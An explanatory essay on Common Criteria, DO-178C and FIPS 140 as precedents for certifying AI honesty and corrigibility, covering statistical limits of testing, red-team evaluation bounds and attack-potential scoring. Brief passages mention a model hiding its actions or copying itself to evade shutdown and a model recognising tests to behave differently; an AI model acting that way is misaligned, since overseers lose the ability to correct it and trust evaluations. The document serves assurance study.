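# Common Criteria, DO-178C and FIPS 140 as precedents for certifying properties that are hard to test

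## What do the three regimes certify, and who does the certifying?

Common Criteria, DO-178C and FIPS 140 are standards that governments use to decide whether they can trust computing technology. Common Criteria covers the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. DO-178C covers aircraft software, and FIPS 140 covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data and hold the keys. Each standard has a regime, a standing arrangement of applicants, examiners and public authorities for deciding whether particular products meet it.

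All three regimes deal with claims that something will never happen, whatever the input and whoever the attacker. A ministry buying a firewall needs it to have no hole an attacker can exploit. An aviation authority needs flight-control software to have no error that could bring down the aircraft, and an agency encrypting its files needs a module that will not leak the key. No one can check these claims by trying every case, because there are too many cases and the worst failures are too rare to turn up in any practical amount of testing. The regimes therefore require other evidence besides tests, such as design documents and records of reviews, and set graded levels for how much of this evidence an applicant must supply. Buyers and regulators of AI face a similar problem with trained models, because nobody can establish a model's honesty by asking it every possible question.

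### Three standards and three kinds of approval

Six governments (Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States) developed the Common Criteria in the 1990s, mainly so that companies selling to defence and intelligence customers would face one set of requirements instead of several. The text is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, whose first part ISO (2026) reissued in May. Each vendor writes a Security Target, which states what the evaluation covers, against which threats and under which assumptions, rather than following a fixed list of features. The vendor often builds it from a Protection Profile, a reusable set of requirements for one class of product. A successful vendor receives a certificate and a place on public lists of certified products. Common Criteria's *News and Events* records a 2017 decision to archive certificates after five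 years on the international list.

Much of the demand in the United States comes from a purchasing rule called CNSSP No. 11. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's audit *The National Information Assurance Partnership’s Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), the policy requires heads of departments and agencies to choose from the national list when they buy commercial products for national security systems, which include intelligence, cryptologic and weapons systems.

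DO-178C came out of the aviation industry and is published by RTCA, an American standards organisation. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent document as ED-12C. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* dates the first version to 1981 and the current one to 2011. No law obliges a manufacturer to follow it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it an acceptable means of showing compliance with the airworthiness regulations, "but not the only means". The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), but requires any alternative to ensure an equivalent level of software safety and have the agency's approval. In practice,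 few applicants have had reason to use an alternative. Holloway (2015), in *Explicate ‘78*, described compliance with the previous version as the primary route to approval for airliner software for about two decades.

The applicant receives an approval of something larger than the software, such as a type certificate, which covers the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller, or a TSO authorization, which covers a piece of equipment built to a minimum standard published by the FAA. The software has no certificate of its own, and approval on one aircraft does not automatically apply to another. Under the FAA circular, an applicant who wants to reuse old software must review its service history and show that its level is high enough for the new installation.

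FIPS 140 is a Federal Information Processing Standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they use cryptography to protect sensitive information. NIST runs the validation programme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the vendor receives a numbered certificate for a specific module and version. Cryptosmith's *Computer Security Product Evaluations*, an overview by the security writer Rick Smith, calls a current FIPS 140 certification irreplaceable for cryptographic products in the US and Canada, and says customers elsewhere may accept it or ask for Common Criteria.

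A Common Criteria authority certifies a product, and the FIPS 140 programme validates a module. An aviation authority accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance when it approves an aircraft or a piece of equipment. The advertising phrase "DO-178C certified" is therefore loose. It usually means that a supplier has prepared the evidence that an applicant for aircraft approval will need.

### Who examines, who decides and who pays

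In every regime, an applicant seeks approval, an examiner reviews the evidence in detail, and an authority makes the decision. In the two security regimes, the examiner is an officially accredited commercial evaluation laboratory. In the US version of Common Criteria, the authority is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency (NSA) runs. As the DoD Office of Inspector General describes the process, the vendor first picks one of nine laboratories. Together they select the features to test and the Protection Profiles to test against, and they draft the Security Target. The laboratory then checks the product's security features against the profile, searches public records for known vulnerabilities, tests for them and writes a report. NIAP staff review the report for accuracy and completeness and, if satisfied, certify and list the product. NSA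 (2023) presents the listing as approval for purchase by the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, among other users of national security systems.

Aviation has no equivalent of the independent laboratory. The applicant's own engineers do the reviews and tests. In its circular, the FAA asks the applicant to submit a core set of documents and to provide any of the others on request. If the FAA chooses not to take part in the detailed liaison, the applicant can satisfy that part of the guidance by producing the specified records. The FAA also appoints private engineers or organisations, called designees, to make findings on its behalf. They do much of the examining, and many of them work for the manufacturer whose software they review.

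In all three regimes, the party being examined pays the examiner. A vendor negotiates a contract with a Common Criteria or FIPS 140 laboratory and pays its bill, and an aircraft manufacturer pays its designees' salaries or fees. This gives a laboratory a commercial reason to be easy to work with. To counter that incentive, the authority can question a report or refuse a certificate, and the accreditor can end a laboratory's business.

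The European Union has its own scheme based on Common Criteria, which has issued certificates since February 2025 and lets private companies act as certification bodies. According to *EUCC*, a guide to the scheme by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, laboratories and certification bodies need accreditation to work at the "substantial" level of assurance. For the "high" level, they also need authorisation from a national cybersecurity authority, and a laboratory must show that it can judge a product's resistance to attackers with significant skills and resources.

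Because applicants chose the scope of the evaluation, they could leave a product's core feature untested, as happened in a case described in the Inspector General's audit. The software company Ivanti markets its Connect Secure product as a virtual private network (VPN), a tool for reaching an office network through an encrypted tunnel, but had it evaluated against the profile for network devices instead of the one for VPNs. NIAP certified it in February 2024 without any test of the VPN function, and the public list did not clearly show the omission. This was unusual, since more than 97 percent of the VPN products on the list had been evaluated against a VPN profile. But the rules allowed it until February 2025, when NIAP began to require a profile that covers a product's core feature. The audit also found confusion about NIAP's power to withdraw a certification. NSA officials told the auditors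 that NIAP had no policy for removing products from the list, although NIAP's own manual provided for withdrawing a certification on conclusive evidence that a product no longer met its criteria.

Countries recognise each other's certificates only by agreement. The Common Criteria portal lists 18 countries that issue certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement and another 18 that only recognise them. The United Kingdom, one of the founders, went from issuing certificates to only recognising them in 2019. In a statement that Common Criteria published, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the change to weak market demand and the diminishing relevance of evaluating products one at a time.

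### Assurance, requirements and evidence

Assurance is justified confidence that a product has a stated property. Common Criteria (2022) defines it more narrowly, as "grounds for confidence" that the product meets its security functional requirements. A product can have the property without assurance. For example, a program that one careful engineer wrote over a weekend, with no records or outside review, may be secure, but its buyer has no assurance that it is.

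The requirements divide in the same way. A functional requirement states what the product must do, for example that a firewall must lock an administrator's account after five wrong passwords. An assurance requirement states what people must do and show to give others reason to believe that the product meets its functional requirements, for example that the laboratory must rerun a sample of the developer's tests of that lock.

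Evidence also comes in two kinds. Process evidence records how people developed and reviewed the product, such as a signed checklist showing that a second engineer compared the code with the specification. Product evidence comes from examining or testing the product itself, such as the log of an attempted break-in. The Common Criteria definition of an assurance requirement includes both, since it covers the conditions under which a developer builds and delivers the product as well as the evaluator's actions.

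DO-178C relies heavily on process. The FAA describes the guidance as objectives for each stage of the software's life, activities that can meet those objectives, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. Its stated purpose is software that does its job "with a level of confidence in safety that complies with airworthiness requirements", but Holloway pointed out that the text does not directly explain how meeting the objectives produces that confidence. An assurance case is the structured argument that leads from evidence to the claim that a system has a stated property. Holloway calls DO-178C's assurance case implicit and sets out to write it down. Because the argument is implicit, an inspector can confirm that an applicant has met every objective without learning why meeting them should make an aircraft safer.

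All three regimes set their requirements in levels. An assurance level grades how much rigor and evidence support a claim, and a higher one does not mean a better product. The seven Evaluation Assurance Levels of Common Criteria (EAL1 to EAL7) are assurance levels in exactly this sense, and the five software levels of DO-178C nearly are. FIPS 140 is a partial exception because a higher level also means more protection in the module itself. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a vendor's guide to the current version, describes the four levels as running from basic software-only modules to fully hardened ones that withstand environmental attacks.

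| Regime | Object | Levels | What sets the level | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | An IT product, within the limits its Security Target draws | EAL1 to EAL7, or the assurance requirements of a Protection Profile; "substantial" and "high" in the EU scheme | The vendor's choice, or the profile that a buyer or scheme demands | A certification body (NIAP in the US) |
| DO-178C | Software in airborne systems and equipment | A (most demanding) to E | The severity of the failure that the software could cause | The aviation authority (FAA, EASA), when it approves the aircraft or equipment |
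| FIPS 140 | A cryptographic module | 1 to 4 (most demanding) | The vendor's choice, guided by what customers require | NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |

The regimes differ most in what determines the level. In aviation, a safety assessment of the whole system sets the minimum level the applicant must meet, based on what a failure would do to the aircraft. A security vendor can usually aim for whatever level its customers will accept.

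### Honesty and corrigibility as things to certify

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including untested ones. Fragility is the textbook example, since a glass is fragile even while it sits unbroken on the shelf. When people describe an AI model as honest, they attribute a disposition to it, so their claim also covers answers they haven't seen.

A trained model is honest if it is disposed to assert only what its own information supports and to avoid creating false impressions in other ways, such as leaving out a fact that would change the reader's mind. Honesty differs from accuracy, since a model that repeats an error from its training data is mistaken rather than dishonest. A model that claims to have run a test it skipped is dishonest, even if the test would have passed. Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction, modification or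 shutdown by the people responsible for the system. A corrigible model may object to an order to stop, but it still stops, and it does not evade the order by hiding what it is doing or copying itself elsewhere.

The case for certifying a model's corrigibility and honesty resembles the case for certifying firewalls. A hospital that lets a model update patient records can check some of the entries, but it depends on the model's dispositions for the rest. The developer has the training records and access to the model's internals, while the hospital has neither. A thousand hospitals could each commission their own examination, or they could all rely on one that an authority has checked. Corrigibility is especially valuable to a regulator as a fallback, because people can still switch off and repair a corrigible model that turns out to have some other fault. Honesty makes supervision easier, since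 supervisors can rely more on a model's account of its own work. A regulator that wanted to make either property a condition of sale would need a document to base its decision on, and proposals for graded audits of AI developers already exist.

Common Criteria lets the writer of a Security Target add security requirements that are not in the standard's catalogue, so a developer could write one stating that a model never deceives its operator. Getting a meaningful verdict on that requirement would be much harder than writing it. The introduction to Common Criteria does not claim that the criteria apply outside IT security, and it warns that unsuitable methods or irrelevant properties "can result in meaningless evaluation results". A laboratory that received this Security Target would first have to find an evaluation method that could show the requirement to be false.

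## Why can testing alone not show that such a property holds?

The obvious method is to give the model a great many tasks and check whether it ever deceives anyone. Aviation engineers have long debated how much a clean record of this kind shows about flight software, where the claims are just as strict. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did the calculations in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and concluded that a test able to support the usual claims about such software would have to run for longer than anyone could wait.

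### How long a test would have to run

A program fails when it receives an input that triggers one of its faults, not because it wears out. The timing of that input is a matter of chance, and Littlewood (2000) used this point in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* to defend applying probability to software.

Suppose that every input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, regardless of earlier inputs. The program then handles n inputs in a row correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the program receives K inputs an hour, it receives Kt inputs in t hours. Because p is tiny, the probability of a failure within t hours is very close to 1 − e^(−pKt), and the mean time to failure is 1/(pK) hours.

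Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. Its mean time to failure has to be about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, so a tester who runs one copy until it fails should expect to wait that long. Running ten copies side by side would shorten the expected wait to 114,000 years, and running 10,000 would shorten it to 114 years. Such systems are expensive, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. These figures are also optimistic because they allow for only one observed failure, which gives a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

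The requirement is reasonable. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), even a rate ten times looser, 10⁻⁹ per hour, leaves a chance of about one in ten that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer such a failure within 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, and each adds risk.

Some engineers reject the assumption that p stays constant. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then failed on 29 February 2020. Ten thousand copies running for four hours on an ordinary day would have accumulated more hours than that without meeting the error. If Daniels and Tudor are right, a long run without failures is worth even less than the formula implies.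 They also quote a passage from DO-178C that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

### Why debugging and duplication do not shorten the wait

Developers fix the faults they find, so a program should get more reliable during testing. Reliability growth models use the record of past failures and repairs to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. At ten inputs a second, the 10-hour requirement allows a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Assuming that the trend would continue, they used the model to predict that the program would reach that level after 23 repairs.

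Testers have to find the 23rd bug before they can repair it. It would show up about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take around 340,000 years at normal speed. Across the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that a trend fitted to a handful of early repairs holds at failure rates billions of times lower, where nobody has any data.

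Littlewood and Strigini attributed the slow progress to the order in which faults appear. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, so later faults take longer to find and removing each one improves reliability less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Because a repair can also introduce a new fault, Littlewood advised assessors of safety-critical software to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free time since the last repair.

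A system can take a majority vote among three separately written versions of a program, but how much this improves reliability depends on whether the versions fail independently. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. However, people who solve the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. A longer test could not establish independence for very reliable versions either. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting a century would most likely show no joint failure.

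### The exception for slow systems

Butler and Finelli found one kind of system that testers could check to this standard. It receives few inputs, and testers can run it much faster than real time. Such a system needs far less testing because the length of the test depends on the number of inputs the system must handle correctly during a mission, multiplied by the time each test takes. The table shows their figures for the same 10-hour requirement when each test takes a tenth of a second.

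| Inputs in normal operation | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Flight controls belong in the top row, and their designers cannot move them to a lower one. Butler and Finelli added that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking whether an answer is correct also takes time.

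An emergency system that acts only on rare demands is a better candidate for testing. Littlewood calculated that 99 percent confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands requires about 46,000 demands without a failure. He reported that engineers ran a test of this kind on the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The experts who assessed the software also had other evidence, including extensive analysis of the code. They agreed that the evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, although the original requirement was one in 10,000. A second look at the safety case for the whole plant showed that the weaker figure was enough.

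The number of test tasks is less of an obstacle for language models than for flight software, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and many tasks take only seconds or minutes. But someone still has to judge whether each answer was misleading.

### What a clean record is worth

Testers of critical software often see no failures, and Littlewood and Strigini gave a formula for what they can infer from that. If an observer starts with no opinion about the program and sees it run for t hours without a failure, the chance that it will survive another s hours is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure.

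Someone with good reasons to trust the program beforehand could reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence would then come from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini looked for strong enough reasons in a development method's track record, which can supplement testing, and in mathematical proof. A proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the program, which may not match the real world. They concluded that even if engineers built a system this dependable, they would not know it until it had been in use for a very long time.

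A regulator may be content to know how many trials without a failure would make a failure rate of p or higher hard to believe. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, setting this equal to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, n is about 3/p. For 99 percent confidence, it is about 4.6/p. Here, 95 percent confidence means that a product with a failure rate of p or higher would pass the test at most one time in 20.

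Suppose a developer claims that its model misleads the user in fewer than one task in a million. To support that claim with 95 percent confidence, the developer would have to test the model on about three million tasks and find that it misled no one. A test of 1,000 tasks would prove very little, because a model that misled users once in 10,000 tasks, a hundred times the claimed limit, would still pass about 90 percent of the time.

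*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* describes a 2026 experiment in which a tool was meant to fail at random at rates of one in 1,000, one in 2,000 and one in 10,000 trials. The experiment ran 30 series of up to 50 trials at each rate, and the tool never failed. Someone who saw only these results could have concluded that the tool never fails.

Tests with a few hundred prompts are useful for finding common faults. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is larger than that, but a perfect score on it only shows, at the same confidence, that the rate is below about 0.57 percent, or one in 174.

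### When the test differs from real use

The three-million-task result holds only if the test tasks resemble the model's real work. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) insisted that the mix of inputs must be identical, and gave an example of how a small difference can matter. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, in which the normal function stops. If that combination never occurred in the recorded history but occurs now and then in a new customer's plant, the software will keep failing there despite its perfect record.

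Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as close to each other as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks. Kaur also argues, independently of these measurements, that a clean result sets no limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test tasks to real ones. A model that can recognise a test may break that link even when the test tasks resemble real ones.

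*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) develops one remedy, which is to build a statistical model of the operating conditions and draw test cases from it. The result then depends on the model's accuracy. Engineers can measure weather and traffic for a braking system, but it is harder to predict what a general-purpose assistant's users will ask next year.

The trials must also be independent, which they are not if the tester writes a few templates and varies the wording. In one of Kaur's examples, the prompts come in families of 25. Results within a family are only weakly correlated, yet each prompt provides less than a third as much evidence as an independent one, so the developer would need about ten million tasks instead of three million. The graders must catch every failure too. If they miss half of the misleading answers, the developer needs twice as many tasks.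 And if the developer retrains the model after finding a deception, the count starts again from zero.

### An adversary chooses the input

A failure rate is an average over the inputs that a system normally receives, but an attacker can choose other inputs. For example, a firewall might let through anyone who sends one particular 64-bit number. Random traffic would almost never contain that number, so the firewall would pass any practical number of random tests, yet an attacker who learned the number would get in every time.

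Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, showed why the attacker also has the advantage when neither side knows where the holes are. He imagines a large product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, the attacker, can do 1,000 hours of testing a year, and Brian, the defender, can do ten million. In a year, Paddy should find about one bug and Brian about 10,000. But those are only 1 percent of the total, so there is a 99 percent chance that Brian has missed the bug Paddy found, and one is all Paddy needs. To be sure of stopping him, Brian would have to find every bug. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which do not follow from his inputs, but the argument is the same.)

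Anderson saw some ways around this problem. A single repair, such as a better compiler, may remove a whole class of bugs, and designers can try to keep the security-critical part of a product small enough to search thoroughly. Hostile testers also help. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Anderson observed that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after release.

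A skilled attack can provide far more evidence than random testing. Kaur gives a hypothetical campaign that would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. Ordinary prompts that reveal a failure in an unsafe model one time in 1,000, and in an acceptable one half as often, would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much. But a laboratory can claim this benefit only if it knows both success rates. It could estimate the 90 percent by attacking a model known to be unsafe, but Kaur found that developers almost never publish such a figure. The 10 percent is even harder to measure because doing so requires models already known to be acceptable.

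### When the output reveals nothing

Cryptographic devices can have faults that no amount of output testing can expose. Suppose a manufacturer sells a device that is supposed to generate unpredictable numbers for use as keys. The device encrypts 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on with a strong cipher, using a secret key the manufacturer chose. Its output will pass every practical statistical test, because a cipher whose output failed one would not be strong. But anyone who knows the manufacturer's key can work out every number the device will produce, and so every key its customers will use.

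The 3/p rule does not help here because the fault is not rare. It affects every number the device produces, but each one looks normal, however many are tested. To find the fault, an examiner has to inspect the design and ask where the secret key came from and who else has a copy.

Ordinary testing also cannot measure the strength of the cipher. In *Product Testing and Verification*, a chapter on testing security products, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls years of public cryptanalysis, in which other experts try to break the published design, the best test.

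### A 2026 proposal for certifying AI by sampling

Despite these difficulties, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability and define the range of inputs the certificate covers, such as how much glare a camera image may contain. The developer would then use two sampling tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system would pass if this bound did not exceed the authority's limit. Nobody would need access to the model's internals.

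RoMA makes many randomly altered copies of one input and, for each copy, records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would cross a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random set of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one.

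RoMA uses the bell curve to estimate the probability of failures that never occurred in the sample. On small networks of 300 neurons, its estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1 percent. This result is encouraging for ordinary failure rates, but it is weak evidence of accuracy at rates near one in a billion, where a slight error in the shape of the curve could change the estimate by a large factor. For language models whose input contained random typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth in one exhaustive check, but Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer holds when the scores fail this test.

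The samples must also represent the whole permitted range, because they could otherwise miss a small dangerous region. Real inputs must stay within that range, and the bound does not cover deliberate attacks. A material update to the system, or a change in how people use it, requires a new certificate.

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's emergency braking system and borrow aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Their tools measure failures per input, however, so a camera that supplies many images an hour would need a far stricter limit per image. Even showing that a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per image at 99 percent confidence would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples if the margin came from Hoeffding's inequality alone, or more than 70,000 years at a million samples a second. The braking example is a proof of concept, and they leave certification of a deployed system to future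 work.

Other researchers avoid the bell curve by counting failures. *Lumos* (2025) does this for language models, using independent prompts from a stated distribution, and *CORE-RL* (2026) does it for systems that learn by trial and error, resetting a simulator before each run. Both use an exact formula for the bound, which is much tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when failures are rare. When there are no failures, the formula gives roughly the 3/p rule again, so a claim of one failure in a billion would still take about three billion trials without a failure.

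## How does Common Criteria grade confidence in a product's security?

A laboratory cannot try every attack on a product, but it can study the design, check how the developer works and carry out the attacks that look most promising. Common Criteria breaks this work into small requirements and groups them into seven packages, called Evaluation Assurance Levels, so that a buyer can tell roughly how much of this work the laboratory did.

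### From the Orange Book to Common Criteria

The US Department of Defense published the first widely used criteria, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, in the 1980s. People called them the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. Cryptosmith dates the first completed evaluation to 1984. Each Orange Book class combined security features with assurance. Class C2, for example, required individual logins and an audit trail as well as a certain amount of testing and documentation. These combinations suited military operating systems better than simple devices such as firewalls, which may need few features but a great deal of assurance.

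In the early 1990s France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom separated features from assurance in a joint standard, ITSEC. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002), earlier versions of Windows had earned both the American grade C2 and the European grade E3/F-C2. F-C2 meant that the product had the features of class C2, and E3 was its level of assurance. Common Criteria replaced both standards, along with a Canadian one, and kept the European separation. The vendor lists the features in the Security Target, and the EAL rates only the evidence.

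### A smart card chip from Security Target to certificate

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified a family of Infineon smart card chips on 19 December 2025. The chips are small computers that run a card's operating system and applications, which other companies may write. BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2025-12-0001* (2025) records what Infineon claimed and how a laboratory checked those claims.

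Infineon built its Security Target on a 2014 Protection Profile for security chips. The chip must keep the data in its memory secret and intact, even if an attacker measures its power consumption, probes its circuits, makes it malfunction or physically alters it. It must also provide encryption and random numbers for the card's software.

The evaluation covered the chip, its firmware and several optional software libraries, but not the finished card. The Security Target assumes that whoever writes the card's software will handle keys properly and that the card's manufacturer will protect the chip's software loader from misuse. If either fails, the card may be insecure even though the chip meets every requirement. BSI did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms, which German law leaves out of the certificate, but its report warns that Triple-DES, an older cipher the chip offers,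 gives less than 120 bits of security and may be unsuitable for some uses.

The laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, began with Infineon's own tests, which ranged from simulations of the design to checks on the production line. It repeated tests with different settings and equipment and added some of its own. Its evaluators compared the finished chip with the layout in the design files, then attacked it with and without physical tampering. They concluded that it resists attackers with "high attack potential", the top grade on a scale of how capable an attacker has to be.

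BSI monitored the work to keep ratings consistent between laboratories, and issued the certificate a day after the evaluation ended. The certificate gives the chip EAL5, with additional or stricter requirements in ten areas, and EAL6 for part of its security functions. It applies only to the listed versions when they are used as the documents prescribe. BSI states that the certificate does not guarantee or endorse the product.

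### What each level adds

Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) defines the levels. Each one includes everything in the level below, sometimes in a stricter form. The table shows the main additions.

| Level | Design evidence | Testing | Life-cycle controls | Attacker resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic description of functions and interfaces | Laboratory tests the product against that description | A unique label for the version | Basic; laboratory searches only for publicly known weaknesses |
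| EAL2 | Basic design and security architecture | Developer supplies test results and laboratory checks a sample | Version control, secure delivery | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller description of the design | Developer shows how fully the tests cover the security functions | Security of the development site, a defined life cycle | Basic |
| EAL4 | Complete interface specification, design of each module, source code or hardware design | Same types of test as EAL3 | Automated version control, defined development tools | Enhanced-Basic |
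| EAL5 | Semi-formal specification and design, well-structured internals | Tests reach individual modules | Version control extends to development tools | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Formal model of security policies, complete mapping from design to implementation | More rigorous coverage | Stricter site security, full automation of version control | High |
| EAL7 | Formal specification and formal high-level design | Tests reach the implementation and laboratory confirms all the developer's results | A life cycle with measurable progress | High |

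A laboratory can carry out an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help. From EAL2 it needs the developer's design information and test results, and from EAL4 it also needs the source code, or the equivalent for hardware. The developer must make the code for all the security functions available, although according to the standard the analysis draws on a subset of it.

EAL4 is also the highest level that an existing product is likely to reach at reasonable cost. In the mid to late 1990s, vendors reported spending between $1 million and $2.5 million on evaluations comparable to EAL4. At EAL5 and above, developers usually have to design the product with the evaluation in mind, because it is hard to simplify the structure of a large, tangled program afterwards.

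A semi-formal description uses a restricted notation with defined meanings, such as a state diagram. A formal description uses mathematics, so developers can prove statements about it. At EAL6 a developer might write a formal model of the rules for reading files and prove that no permitted sequence of operations gives a user access to another user's secrets. EAL7 extends the formal work to the specification and the high-level design.

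Neither level requires a mathematical proof that the finished code implements the design. A programmer could still type "greater than" instead of "less than" in the line that checks a user's clearance, and the proof about the model would still hold. Evaluators have to catch such a mistake by tracing the design into the code and testing. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same gap in proofs of reliability.

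Common Criteria restricts the practical use of EAL7 to products with a narrow security function that suits extensive formal analysis. Vendors have claimed EAL7 for data diodes, which let data flow between networks in only one direction. France certified ProvenCore, a small operating system, at EAL7 in 2019.

A vendor must meet all of a level's requirements to claim it. The vendor can also add individual requirements, and often marks this with a plus sign, as in EAL4+.

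### How evaluators score an attack

The last column of the table depends on a family of requirements called AVA_VAN, short for vulnerability analysis. At AVA_VAN.1, the evaluator looks for published weaknesses and tests whether they affect the product. From AVA_VAN.2, the evaluator also studies the design documents to find new weaknesses, and from AVA_VAN.3 also examines the implementation. The evaluator then attacks the product and estimates the effort each successful attack would take, which is called the attack potential.

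The top two of AVA_VAN's five grades have not always had separate evaluation methods. In FMV's *Scheme Note 11*, Sweden's certification body observed that an earlier version of the standard described AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 identically except for the strength of the attacker. The official methodology at the time had no method for AVA_VAN.5, so the Swedish evaluators had to use the AVA_VAN.4 method and assume a stronger attacker.

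For most products, evaluators score attacks with a general table from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), but smart cards have their own table. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, the smart card method separately scores two phases of an attack that the general method combines. Identification is inventing the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is repeating it on another card, usually by a different attacker who has step-by-step instructions. Scoring the phases separately matters because an expert may need months to devise an attack that others can copy in an afternoon once the instructions are online.

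This invented example uses the smart card tables in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). An expert evaluator wants the secret key inside a chip. A laser pulse at the right moment makes the chip miscalculate, and comparing the faulty results with correct ones reveals the key. The evaluator needs more than a month and 20 chips, some of which the laser destroys. The evaluator also needs documents that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement. The laser workstation counts as "specialized" because it costs between €10,000 and €200,000. A less skilled attacker with instructions and the same equipment could then extract the key from another card within a week.

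| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than one month | 5 | Less than one week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted | 2 | Public | 0 |
| Access | Fewer than 30 chips | 1 | Fewer than 10 chips | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized | 3 | Specialized | 4 |
| Total | | 16 | | 10 |

The attack scores 26 points. Under the smart card rules, 16 to 20 points means the product resists attackers with Basic potential, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. A chip with this weakness therefore resists Moderate attackers but fails AVA_VAN.5, which requires resistance to High ones. The result depends only on the easiest attack.

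Suppose the developer then makes the chip repeat each calculation and vary its timing. The evaluator needs 50 chips to find a way around these defences, which adds one point. Repeating the attack now takes an expert up to a month and 20 chips, which adds six. The total rises to 33 and the chip passes, even though the attack still works.

The chip would no longer pass if laser workstations became cheap enough to count as standard equipment, because its score would drop by four points to 29. The result also depends on what the attacker gains. If the key were a master key shared by every card, nobody would have to repeat the attack, so the exploitation phase would add no points, leaving a score of 17 and only Basic resistance.

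Evaluators sometimes save time by using chips with certain protections switched off, or with secrets they already know. They then add as many as nine points to the attack's score, depending on how hard such chips are to obtain. They also estimate what the attack would score without these chips, and normally use the lower score.

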